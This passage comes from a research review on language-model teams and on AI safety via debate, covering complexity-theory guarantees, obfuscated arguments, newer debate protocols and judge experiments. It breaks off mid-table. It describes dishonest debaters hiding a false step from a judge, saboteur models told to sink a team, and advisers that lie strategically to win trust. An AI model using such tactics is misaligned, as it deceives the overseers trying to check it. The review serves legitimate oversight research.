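The last row follows from the first two. With four characters, the three members' success rates add up to 106 per cent. The vote is right whenever at least two members are, and it was right only 17 per cent of the time, so the members' successes seldom overlapped. Even with the largest possible overlap, 71 per cent of the puzzles must have been solved by at least one member.

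Discussion scored 33 to 52 points higher than the vote but still fell short of truth-wins, by a wide margin on the harder puzzles. The vote is a weak baseline for a team like this because two poor solvers can outvote a good one, and it did worse than the average member. Discussion gave the good solver a chance to convince the others, but Wu and colleagues conclude that the strongest member limits what a team can achieve.

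The experiments did not include the fairest alternative, a vote over many attempts by the strongest model. On a puzzle with eight characters, each team member responds 18 times, so the discussion takes as much computation as dozens of separate attempts. The tie-breaking model may also have supplied some of the right answers.

Wu and colleagues ran a regression on 745 games to estimate how each factor affected the share of roles that a team got right. Other things being equal, teams that started out 10 points more accurate finished about 6 points more accurate. Each extra character lowered the final score by 3 points, and a fourth team member raised it by about 7. But the fourth member was always the strongest model, so the gain may have come entirely from that model's strength rather than the team's size. Neither a second round of discussion nor letting models see each other's confidence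 made a clear difference.

Teams with no clear majority at the start scored 8.5 points higher, much as human groups given hidden-profile tasks did better when they disagreed at first. Diversity helped a little if all the models were capable. A mix of Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini did slightly better than three copies of GPT-5-nano.

An early majority was hard to overturn. Models that started in a correct majority kept the right answer more than 97 per cent of the time. When the majority was wrong, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke with it in 34 per cent of cases, GPT-5-mini in 30 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in the default team, in under 4 per cent. Wu and colleagues also report that models that followed sound reasons were right far more often than models that didn't. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because they gave the puzzle's solution to the model that rated the reasons.

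### The argumentative theory, tried on models

Mercier and Sperber's argumentative theory holds that people reason better when they have to answer each other's criticism. Pecher (2026), in *Social Reasoning in Machines*, a master's thesis at the University of Bath, asks whether the same is true of language models. It tests three hypotheses:

- Discussion makes strong reasoners better and weak ones worse.
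- It works in the way the theory describes. Models judge others' arguments better than they produce their own, valid arguments change their minds, and the group needs diverse members.
- Researchers can use models' behaviour in discussion to compare them.

In the main experiment, Mistral Large, Nemotron Nano 3, Qwen3 Coder and the much smaller Ministral 3 answered 100 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. Each model then criticised the others' answers, with instructions to point out errors, and revised its own. They did this for four rounds, and Pecher ran the whole experiment three times.

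The models' scores rose overall and moved closer together. The scores mostly stayed the same when each model revised its answers alone or was told not to revise them. When the criticism was irrelevant, the smaller models got worse. Groups of four copies of the same model (Llama 3 8B, Gemma 3 27B or Mistral Large) did not improve either, which agrees with Choi and colleagues' results.

Pecher accepts the first hypothesis with the caveat that the strongest model has no better model to learn from. This caveat seems to matter a great deal. On ten questions examined more closely, Mistral Large, the strongest model, gave seven fewer right answers over four rounds of discussion than when it revised alone, while the other three models together gave 21 more. The weaker models seem to have learned from stronger ones, but these results don't show that the group found answers none of its members had.

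On the same ten questions, a right answer followed about 90 per cent of valid criticisms and 53 per cent of invalid ones. But Pecher counted a criticism as valid if it supported the right answer. On an easy question, the critics and the model they criticise will probably all be right anyway, so the gap may partly reflect how easy each question was.

The evidence for the third hypothesis has a similar problem. With eight other models as critics, Gemma 3 4B improved from 51 to 78 per cent in three rounds and overtook the larger Gemma 3 27B, which went from 72 to 74. Pecher takes this as a sign that the smaller model is better at correcting itself, but that model might just copy its critics more readily. The critics included Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3.

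The thesis has no significance tests and doesn't compare the groups with a vote, which might have done as well without any criticism. The results are therefore far from enough to support Pecher's suggestion that collective reasoning is universally better than solitary reasoning, for machines as well as people. The models also learned to argue from human writing, so their results are not an independent test of a theory about human argument.

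### Whether a team uses its best member

*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) compared mixed teams with both baselines and with truth-wins. Each team had four models of differing ability from OpenAI and Anthropic. The models discussed 100 questions from each test for four rounds and then voted.

| Test and best member | Vote without discussion | After discussion | Best member | Truth-wins |
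|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro, academic subjects (GPT-5) | 83% | 86% | 86.5% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond, advanced science (o4-mini) | 73% | 76% | 78% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions (Claude Opus 4.5) | 44% | 51% | 52% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, very hard questions (GPT-5) | 14% | 28% | 29% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500, mathematics (GPT-4o-mini) | 61% | 63% | 73.5% | 79% |

Discussion beat the vote on every test but never beat the best member, though only on MATH-500 was the gap to the best member large enough that it is probably not chance. Choi and colleagues' results differ because identical copies have no extra knowledge to share, so a vote already captures most of the benefit of a group. In an unequal team, weak members can outvote a strong one, and discussion partly corrects this. A user who knows which model is strongest can do as well or better by asking it alone.

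Pappu and colleagues also told teams which member was most expert on each question. This raised the average score over the five tests from 61 to 68 per cent, closing more than half of the gap to the truth-wins average of 74 per cent.

Working as a team didn't help language models on a task from studies of human teams, in which members rank 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the moon. The error is the sum of how many places each item is from its correct position. One member, the expert, was a copy of Claude 3.5 Haiku or GPT-4o-mini that had the official reasoning behind the right ranking. The expert alone had an error of about 15, while its team had an error of about 25, whether or not the others knew who the expert was. When all four members had the expert's information, the team's error was 16, so discussion in itself did little harm.

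The transcripts show that teams went wrong because non-experts kept proposing compromises, such as moving the heating unit to eighth place when the expert wanted it lower. Errors were larger in teams that compromised more and smaller in teams that deferred more to the expert. Teams also fell further short of the expert as they grew from two members to four and eight. Casari and colleagues' human groups similarly settled on the middle offer for a company. Pappu and colleagues suspect that training models to be agreeable causes them to compromise, but they did not test models without that training.

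### When coordination costs more than it gains

The tests described so far require a single answer. When models have to carry out a series of actions, a team must also divide the work and keep track of it. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared teams with single agents on six kinds of task, giving both the same total allowance of steps. It tested nine models from 2025 or slightly earlier, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table shows average success rates for single agents and for the best and worst of four ways of organising a team.

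| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

How well a team of language models does depends on whether the work splits into separate parts. In financial analysis, one agent can read the news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations, and a coordinator then combines their findings. To craft an object in Minecraft, an agent looks up the recipe, puts the materials in place and crafts it. Each step depends on the last, so a team uses up its allowance on messages about a job that one agent could finish in three moves. Teams did very well on the financial task and very badly on the Minecraft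 one, though Kim and colleagues gave the two almost the same score for complexity (0.41 and 0.42), so complexity can't explain the difference. Work that splits into separate parts also favoured human groups in Hu and colleagues' twenty tasks. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) draws the same distinction between parallel and sequential work.

Teams whose agents worked separately and had their results joined together did worst on every task except the command-line ones, where they did best. Joining results differs from voting because nobody compared the agents' answers. Coordination also added overhead, ranging from 58 per cent for agents that never communicated with each other to 515 per cent for teams with both a coordinator and direct messages between members. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) likewise finds that efficiency does not change in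 proportion to the number of agents.

Kim and colleagues suggest that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time, but this is at best a rough guide. The best teams still gained a little on office tasks, where single agents succeeded 63 per cent of the time, but gained almost nothing on command-line tasks, where single agents succeeded only 34 per cent of the time.

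### Hidden profiles for models

A team may have to work together if each member knows something the others don't. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built 65 hidden-profile tasks for models. In one, four agents choose whether to evacuate people to a hill, a town or a city. They all know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to the hill, the city's hotels have supplies, and the town offers shelter and volunteers. Only one agent knows that the river is almost up to the bridge to the city, and only one knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The other two each know half of the news that a fire has stopped a truck heading for the tunnel to the town. The right choice is the hill, which has a driveway as well as the trails.

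Across 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta, groups chose correctly 30 per cent of the time after discussion, compared with 81 per cent for single models that had all the facts. Groups of Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to matching the single model, at 67 per cent against 98 per cent, while discussion did not improve the results of GPT-5-nano groups. People had the same difficulty. On three of the tasks, discussion raised their success rate from 13 to 39 per cent and that of GPT-4.1 from 1 to 23 per cent.

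The models could use the facts once they had them. On a sample of 18 tasks, Li and colleagues made every agent share all its information in the first round. Success rose from 4 to 93 per cent with GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 98 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Merely instructing GPT-4.1 to share everything was much less effective, with 47 per cent success on three tasks.

A short procedure did nearly as well as full disclosure, even though it didn't tell the agents that their information differed. For two rounds, each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Then each agent summed up the evidence and voted. GPT-4.1's score rose from 4 to 80 per cent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 17 to 73 per cent. The gain would probably be smaller on the full set of tasks, where Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55 per cent without the procedure.

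Neither longer discussions nor larger groups solved the problem, a point *Consilience* (2026) also makes. GPT-4.1 did best after 15 rounds of discussion and worse after 20. Discussion added 35 points in groups of three but less than one point in groups of seven, although the larger groups had different tasks.

Dissent had mixed effects. Having one of four agents take a dissenting stance raised GPT-4.1's score from 23 to 49 per cent on three tasks, much as a devil's advocate helped human groups. The same change cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 89 to 31 per cent. If a group already shares its facts well, an objector may add little and may disrupt its consensus.

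### One member who argues for a wrong answer

Unlike those dissenters, a saboteur has a particular wrong answer to promote, and can harm a group without persuading anyone. Suppose five models choose between two answers by majority vote and each is right 70 per cent of the time. The group is right 84 per cent of the time. If one of the five always votes for the wrong answer, that falls to 65 per cent, so discussion has to raise the group's accuracy by 19 percentage points just to undo the damage.

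Pappu and colleagues tested the effect of a saboteur on teams of Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, using the moon task and a similar one about a fire at sea. They gave one member the worst possible ranking and told it to make the team do badly. The teams' rankings got only slightly worse, regardless of team size. Pappu and colleagues suggest that the teams' tendency to compromise, which had weakened the expert's influence, also weakened the saboteur's. In a 2024 experiment that Pecher describes, discussion improved accuracy on TruthfulQA even though one model was promoting plausible falsehoods.

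Ranking 15 items is a forgiving test because a team can partly give in to a saboteur and still get most of the order right. A team choosing between only two answers can't compromise this way. Also, none of the honest members in Pappu and colleagues' experiment had the expert's information, so the experiment doesn't show whether a saboteur could talk a team out of a right answer that one of its members knew.

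## Why a truthful debater should win, and when it may not

Unlike a saboteur's teammates, who take him for an ally, the judge in a debate protocol knows from the start that both debaters want to win. Each debater gains by exposing the other's mistakes. Computer scientists have worked out mathematically when this arrangement should favour the truth.

### The protocol

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, wanted a way to train AI systems on questions that are too hard for people to judge directly. In their protocol:

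1. Two AI debaters, Alice and Bob, see a question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information.
5. One debater's win is the other's loss.

The debates are a form of training. Afterwards, a user can ask a question and take the answer given at step 2 without holding a debate. Alice and Bob may choose the same answer, so neither has to lie.

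Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali because it is warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. If Alice later switches to Hawaii, she loses, because she has conceded that Bali is better than Alaska.

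A debate can be short because it follows a single line of argument instead of covering every consideration. Irving and colleagues compare debate to a game of Go between two experts. An amateur can't tell which opening move is best but can see who won, and the result is evidence about the opening.

The scheme depends on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a debater does best by telling the truth, because a capable opponent will expose a lie. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the assumption is true in a given setting.

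The evidence from language models is mixed. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that models argue more persuasively for what they believe, which helps the truth if those beliefs are mostly true. But in direct comparisons, models' arguments against their own beliefs received higher ratings for quality, especially clarity and relevance. Models also gained a significant advantage from speaking second.

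If the judge rewarded both debaters for being honest, Alice and Bob could agree on the same convincing lie and both collect the reward, because the judge has no independent way to measure honesty. Opposed payoffs give each of them a reason to break such an agreement. The debaters also need to be about equally able, or the stronger one could tell lies that the weaker one can't refute. Training one model against a copy of itself meets this requirement.

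### Narrowing a dispute to one step

The theoretical case for debate comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. A computation counts as manageable if its number of steps is at most polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. A computation that takes 2ⁿ steps quickly becomes impractical as n grows.

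A judge limited to polynomial time can solve some problems alone. With one adviser, he can also solve problems in the class NP, whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. If a second adviser can object, the judge can solve still harder problems, and each further round of replies may expand the range of problems he can solve.

Irving and colleagues show that if the debaters play perfectly and have a polynomial number of turns, the judge can correctly decide every problem in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

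PSPACE includes finding the winning move in many board games. Amir and colleagues' game, in which players extend a path until one of them is stuck, is one of these games. Its winning moves are hard to recognise, but anyone could watch two perfect players continue from a disputed move and see which one got stuck.

Counting prime numbers shows how a debate narrows a dispute. Suppose Alice says there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She must say how many are in each half of the range, and Bob picks the half whose count he thinks is wrong. They then repeat this with that half.

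| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Her counts for the two halves | Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 and 3 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 15 |

Alice now has to claim that 15 is prime, but the judge can see that it is 3 × 5. He only had to check that each pair of counts added up to the previous count and then test a single number, without counting the primes himself. If Alice had correctly said six and kept to the truth, every challenge would have led to a true claim. Because each round halves the range, even a million numbers take only 20 rounds.

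A judge may need to read very little of a debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) analyse a version in which Alice writes out every step of a computation and Bob points to one he says is wrong. For a computation with a million elementary steps, the judge needs to read at most 23 bits, 20 to find the step and three to check it. They prove that for any problem debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits the judge must read grows only logarithmically with the problem's size.

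These theorems replace the human judge with an algorithm that never gets tired or confused. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy, and they worry that people will cling to their existing beliefs or lose track of a long debate. The theorems also assume the debaters have unlimited computing power. In the example with primes, Bob has to know which half of the range contains the error. That is easy with 16 numbers, but with enough numbers no real debater could do it.

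### A false step that nobody can find

That gap mattered when people tried debating. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) describe tests of the protocol in which human debaters argued about physics questions before human judges. They found ways to counter several dishonest tactics, such as making an ambiguous statement and later choosing whichever meaning is more convenient. With AI debaters, the remedy for this tactic is to save a copy of the debater when it makes a statement. The opponent can later question the copy, which has no record of the debate after that point.

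They had no remedy for what they call the obfuscated-arguments problem. Suppose Alice defends a false answer with a 100-step argument in which one step is false, but neither she nor Bob can tell which. Bob may be certain that her conclusion is wrong, perhaps because he reached the right answer another way, but he can honestly say only that any particular step is probably true.

If the judge examines one step at random, he has a 1 per cent chance of finding the error. Suppose he starts out thinking it equally likely that the argument is sound or has one false step. A flawed argument passes ten random checks 90 per cent of the time, so if he examines ten steps and they are all true, his confidence in Alice should rise only from 50 to 53 per cent.

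The judge can't just distrust long arguments, because an honest debater may need one too. A dishonest Bob can then say there must be a mistake somewhere, just as an honest Bob would about a flawed argument. Being fairly sure of each step isn't enough either, because a judge who is 99 per cent sure of each of 100 independent steps should be only 37 per cent sure that they are all true.

Alice doesn't have to plant the error herself or know where it is. Barnes and Christiano describe a method in which the dishonest debater keeps choosing claims that would probably be true if her answer were right and have about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. With ten independent claims of this kind, there is a 99.9 per cent chance that at least one is false.

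Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a huge number known to be the product of smaller numbers that nobody has found. Alice says it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. At least one of these claims must be false, but Bob can't say which without making progress on factoring the number. A judge could probably see through Alice's argument, because he might know that factoring is much harder than testing whether a number is prime. Barnes and Christiano were more worried by the physics debates, in which they could find no feature that distinguished the dishonest arguments from honest ones.

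Bob has the right answer and is motivated to demonstrate it, but lacks the ability, which Laughlin and Ellis's conditions for demonstrability also require. The same can happen to a human expert who knows something from long experience, because the reasons that convinced her may not resemble any argument a layperson could check step by step.

### Rules that don't require finding the error

One reply is to restrict debate to arguments that the debaters can check in full. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, give the example of an AI system drafting a long legal contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. A person would take far too long to check every passage for every training example. In their protocols, the debaters do the lengthy checking and the judge settles a single disputed point.

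An honest debater can provably win with a polynomial amount of work, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is. If Alice writes out all 100 steps of her argument and Bob can predict how a person would judge each one, he can go through them, find the false one and point to it.

So the protocol avoids obfuscated arguments by requiring that someone can write out and check the whole argument. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a version that people can check may be too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own reasoning is short.

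In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues instead let Bob admit that he doesn't know where the error is. Alice breaks her claim into smaller claims, and Bob estimates how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks one where she thinks his estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim. If she is right about the direction of his error, she scores more points the larger the error is. In the last round, a human judgement replaces Bob's estimate.

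Bob can now answer the 100-step argument. He says that the conclusion is false and that each step has a 1 per cent chance of being the false one. Alice doesn't know where the error is either, so the step she picks is almost certainly true. Bob gave that step a 99 per cent chance of being true, which is off by only one point, so Alice gains almost nothing.

But Bob can say the same about a sound argument with 100 steps. Each of his estimates is again off by only one point, but this time he is wrong about the conclusion. The protocol therefore protects an honest Alice only if her argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the parts have a limited effect on the conclusion. Formally, if the probability that each part is wrong is at most ε, the probability that the conclusion is wrong must be at most ρε, where ρ is fairly small.

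For a chain of 100 steps that must all be true, ρ is 100. Now suppose the claim is "most studies find the drug effective", and two-thirds of them do. To overturn it, a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, would have to be wrong. For this claim, ρ is only 4.

The main theorem shows that if Alice knows a stable argument and can answer every question it raises, she can earn a good score whatever Bob does. It also shows that whatever strategy Alice uses, Bob has one that keeps her average score low unless her answers are usually right. This second result doesn't require stability, so the protocol should err mostly by rejecting sound but fragile arguments.

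The guarantee has several weaknesses. It holds on average over many questions, not for each one. The bound on Bob's effort contains a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of parts in each round. With ten parts, this factor is about a billion. The proof shows only that a good strategy for Bob exists, and nobody can run the procedure that constructs it because it uses the right answers. Bob would have to find the strategy through training. An earlier version of the main theorem contained an error, which a July 2026 revision corrects by changing the definition of stability.

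The protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes some of these weaknesses. Alice says which parts of her argument are true. Bob can then show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses at once. Otherwise, he picks one part at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues with that part until a person can judge what is left.

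Suppose Alice argues that most of 99 papers support a conclusion because 66 of them do. If there is no majority, she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66, so checking one of them at random would expose an error about a quarter of the time. If she claims only 50, being wrong about one is enough to lose the majority, and a random check may have only a 2 per cent chance of finding it. Bob can object to the second argument for this reason without reading any of the papers.

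Honesty is now the best strategy for each debater whatever the other one does, and the guarantee applies to every question. But when debates have several rounds, it still takes many of them to catch a false answer reliably. If there are five rounds and ρ is 4 in each, one debate is guaranteed only a 1 in 4⁵, or 1 in 1,024, chance of catching a false answer. Being nearly sure would take thousands of debates, although checking everything, with 99 parts in each round, would take about 9.5 billion judgements.

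The same paper proves that no protocol can do fundamentally better on such problems if it uses human judgement as a black box, with access to people's judgements but not to how they reach them. So better rules of this type won't help with a long argument that fails if one step is wrong.

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) doubt that the second debater is always necessary. They object that debate relies on two equally able systems with the right incentives, one of which tells the truth. They prove that a single untrusted system can convince a weak checker if the result of a computation would stay the same despite a small share of wrong answers, or if the source of the answers has a simple algebraic structure. The first condition is much like stability and helps for the same reason. If a false conclusion needs many false steps, spot checks will find one. They suggest making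 human judgements more robust by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

### How debate differs from a team

Debate lacks most of the conditions that helped human teams in experiments such as Cooper and Kagel's signalling game, where teams did especially well.

| Condition | Teams in the signalling game | Debate protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs | The same for both teammates | One debater's win is the other's loss |
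| Talk | Either can ask, answer or give way | Debaters answer each other, and giving way loses |
| Feedback | Results of every round on the screen | The judge's verdict, with no correct answer to compare it with |
| Listener | A partner who faces the same problem | A judge who knows less than either debater |

Players who shared payoffs had no reason to mislead each other, and they rarely talked a partner out of the better move. A debater with a false answer has to try to mislead people. But opposed payoffs can also bring out facts that a friendly group would miss. Groups with a hidden profile spent most of their time discussing what everybody already knew, whereas a debater gains by mentioning any unfamiliar fact that helps their side. In the consensus game, the lie usually won when most of the witnesses profited from it, but a debate with one honest side always has someone who profits from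 the truth.

People still learned while competing in Maciejovsky and Budescu's auctions, but a wrong answer there soon cost them money, and debate is meant for questions on which nobody can give that kind of feedback. Over thousands of training games, Alice and Bob learn what convinces the judge, so they learn what is true only to the extent that true answers are the convincing ones. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) points out that earlier analyses of how debaters learn assumed that the answer they settle on is correct.

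The judge's ability to recognise a good argument matters most. The readers in Trouche and colleagues' study responded much more to good arguments than to bad ones, but each read only one side. A debate judge hears two arguments that may both sound right, and could be misled, just as confident classmates misled some children about the stamp problem.

Cross-examination might have helped those children. In the adult version, about the man who trades a horse, an opponent can ask someone who thinks the profit was only $10 to say how much cash the man had after each deal. If he started with $100, he had $40 after buying the horse for $60, $110 after selling it for $70, $30 after buying it back for $80, and $120 after selling it for $90. To end with $110, the mistaken debater has to get one of these sums wrong, and any child who can add and subtract will notice the error. Debate can therefore help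 people who would struggle to recognise the right answer, by reducing the disagreement to a step they can easily check.

Research on language models gives some support for this. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used an AI judge to train other models. An extra round of rebuttal helped more when the judge was weaker, but the critic could also easily sway a weaker judge.

### Two advisers and one client

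A listener who can't check any of the steps in an argument may judge the speakers by their track records instead. In *Strategic disinformation outperforms honesty in competition for social influence*, Kurvers, Hertz and colleagues (2021) studied two advisers competing for such a listener's trust.

In each round, the client hires one of the two advisers to bet for her on black or white. Both advisers see the same evidence about which colour is more likely, and each announces a probability. The client sees both announcements and then the result. She updates her trust in each adviser by multiplying it by the square of the probability he gave to the colour that came up, then rescales the two figures to add up to 1. She hires whichever adviser she trusts more. The advisers care only about being hired.

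Suppose she has 0.8 of her trust in Ann and 0.2 in Ben, and the evidence gives black a 60 per cent chance. If both advisers report this honestly, her trust doesn't change and she doesn't hire Ben. If Ben says white is certain, he will be wrong 60 per cent of the time, but she wouldn't have hired him anyway. The other 40 per cent of the time, his share of her trust rises to 0.61 and she hires him.

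An adviser therefore does best by staying close to the evidence while he is hired and boldly contradicting his rival while he is ignored. Honesty doesn't help an adviser who is behind, because it makes him indistinguishable from the rival who is ahead.

Kurvers and colleagues tested a milder version on 802 people in seven experiments. A computer played two advisers, an honest one that never lied and a strategic one that lied only when it was not hired and the evidence was weak. When the evidence was weakest, people became more likely to hire the strategic adviser over the 20 rounds, and the increase was statistically significant in all but one of the experiments. When the evidence was strong, the strategic adviser didn't lie and had no clear advantage.

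Groups of five clients who decided by majority vote favoured the strategic adviser about as much as individuals did. So did pairs who had to discuss the choice and agree, although the pairs in Bahrami and colleagues' study had gained from discussing what they saw. People were most likely to switch advisers when they had just lost a bet and the other adviser had recommended the opposite.

The clients didn't lose money through this, because the strategic adviser told the truth whenever they hired it. A real adviser might exploit their trust. The advisers also couldn't give reasons or question each other, as debaters can. The model assumes, too, that clients follow a fixed rule and never ask why an ignored adviser might contradict the favourite. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (2025) studies a judge who chooses the rule for picking a winner, knowing that both sides only want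 to win. It derives limits on how often such a judge will be wrong, but they are weaker when the debaters have private information.

### More debaters on each side

Teams often find answers that individuals miss, but whether a team of truthful debaters beats a team of liars more reliably than one truthful debater beats one liar depends on the judge. An example with invented numbers illustrates this.

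Suppose each truthful member has a 0.5 chance of finding a decisive refutation, and each opposing member has a 0.3 chance of finding a persuasive falsehood. If everyone works independently, the formula for the truth-wins benchmark gives each side's chance of finding at least one good argument. The judge chooses the side with a good argument if only one side has one, and tosses a coin if neither does. The last two columns show how often the truth wins under two different rules for what he does when both sides have one.

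| Members per side | Truthful side finds a refutation | Opposing side finds a falsehood | Gap | Truth wins if the judge can't tell them apart | Truth wins if he always recognises the refutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 60% | 68% |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 62% | 81% |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 57% | 97% |

If the judge can't tell a refutation from a falsehood, adding a second member to each side makes the truthful side slightly more likely to win, but with five members per side it is less likely to win than with one. With five, both teams nearly always have something convincing to say, so the judge has to guess. If the judge can recognise the refutation, each additional member per side makes the truthful side more likely to win.

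Irving and colleagues also consider using extra debaters differently, by having a new pair make the statements at each step. The seventh Alice then has no reason to defend a lie that the second Alice told. But the judge would have to decide at every step which debater did better, and an amateur who can see who won a game of Go usually can't tell which moves won it.

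## Experiments with debaters and judges

Most experiments on debate build on one design. Two debaters read a text that the judge can't see, usually a story of several thousand words. The judge gets a question about the story and two answers, only one of which is right, and each debater defends one. The debaters can quote the story, and in some versions software marks the quotations that match it word for word. The hidden text stands in for what an advanced AI system might know that its overseer doesn't.

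One debater always has the right answer, so the judge's accuracy is also the share of debates that the truthful side wins. Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy. Researchers compare the judge's accuracy in debate with the judge's accuracy without help and in consultancy, where a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can usually ask questions. They normally assign the adviser's answer at random, so it is wrong about half the time.

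### Early results

In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues gave judges human-written arguments for the right and wrong answers to hard questions about long passages. One argument per side didn't make judges more accurate, and neither did a further round of counter-arguments.

Longer debates worked better. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, by Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), skilled human debaters argued about a story the judges could not read. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent after consultancy with a single adviser. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the errors in consultancy to the adviser obscuring the relevant evidence, which is harder when an opponent has read the same story. Debates between copies of GPT-4 did not bring the same benefit.

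In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues found that human judges were right 88 per cent of the time after reading debates between language models, and 60 per cent of the time without help. Weaker models acting as judges were right 76 per cent of the time with debates and 48 per cent without. Judges became more accurate when Khan's team made the debaters more persuasive, partly by having them write several arguments and keep the one that another model found most convincing. This is possibly because the story being debated contains more good evidence for the true answer than for the false one.

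Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images as well as reading, with models as both debaters and judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the adviser was randomly assigned an answer to argue for. Compared with a judge working alone, debate was clearly better only on the reading tasks, where the judge lacked the text, and results on the other tasks were mixed. Stronger debaters made judges somewhat more accurate, but the effect was smaller than in Khan's experiment.

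Part of debate's early success probably came from showing the judge the right passage. A judge who already has the whole problem needs help with reasoning rather than more evidence, and debate provides that help less reliably.

### Contested claims about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose a subject on which judges already had opinions, which they could not have about a story they had never read. From 650 candidates, the researchers selected 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical masks. Someone with broadly correct beliefs could still get this wrong by assuming that all masks work well.

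Each judge first recorded a verdict and a confidence rating. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o then argued opposite sides for three rounds. In others, one copy argued for a side chosen at random. Judges could question the models, which had reference sources to cite. The researchers analysed 448 sessions of each kind.

| Share of correct verdicts | Debate, before and after | Single adviser, before and after |
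|---|---|---|
| All judges | 63% → 70% | 61% → 60% |
| Mainstream beliefs | 64% → 71% | 63% → 56% |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62% → 69% | 59% → 64% |

The truthful side won 70 per cent of the debates, but 63 per cent of the verdicts had already been right before the debates began. Debate did 10 percentage points better than the single adviser overall, 15 points better among mainstream judges and 5 points better among sceptics. The lead among sceptics could be due to chance, as could the difference between the two groups (p = 0.13), so it isn't clear that debate helps mainstream judges more.

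Debate helped mainly by keeping judges from abandoning right answers. Among mainstream judges, 9 per cent of debates turned a right verdict into a wrong one, compared with 23 per cent of sessions with a single adviser. Among sceptics, the difference was not significant. Debate did not correct significantly more wrong verdicts than a single adviser did, however confident the judge had been. Judges who started out more than 70 per cent confident abandoned 13 per cent of their right answers after a debate and 27 per cent after one adviser. They corrected 33 per cent of their wrong answers after a debate and 42 per cent after one adviser, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

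Judges' confidence was also a better guide to their accuracy after a debate than after a consultancy, in which they heard a single adviser. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated confidence and the outcome (1 if the verdict was right, 0 if it was wrong). Lower is better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, so after a consultancy they would have scored better by always saying 50 per cent. They were overconfident in both cases.

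Models judged debates at least as well as people did. GPT-4o was right 70 per cent of the time after debates, and 78.5 per cent when the researchers gave it the background and beliefs of one of the human judges and also told the debaters about them. These results don't show that a weak judge can supervise a strong debater, because GPT-4o was both debater and judge. The experiment also didn't vary the debaters' skill.

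### Is a single adviser a fair comparison?

Consultancy's poor results depend heavily on how often the adviser is wrong. Rahman and colleagues report their results separately for right and wrong advisers:

| Share of final verdicts that were correct | Judge had already agreed with the adviser | Judge had disagreed | All judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser argued for the right answer | 90% | 75% | 84% |
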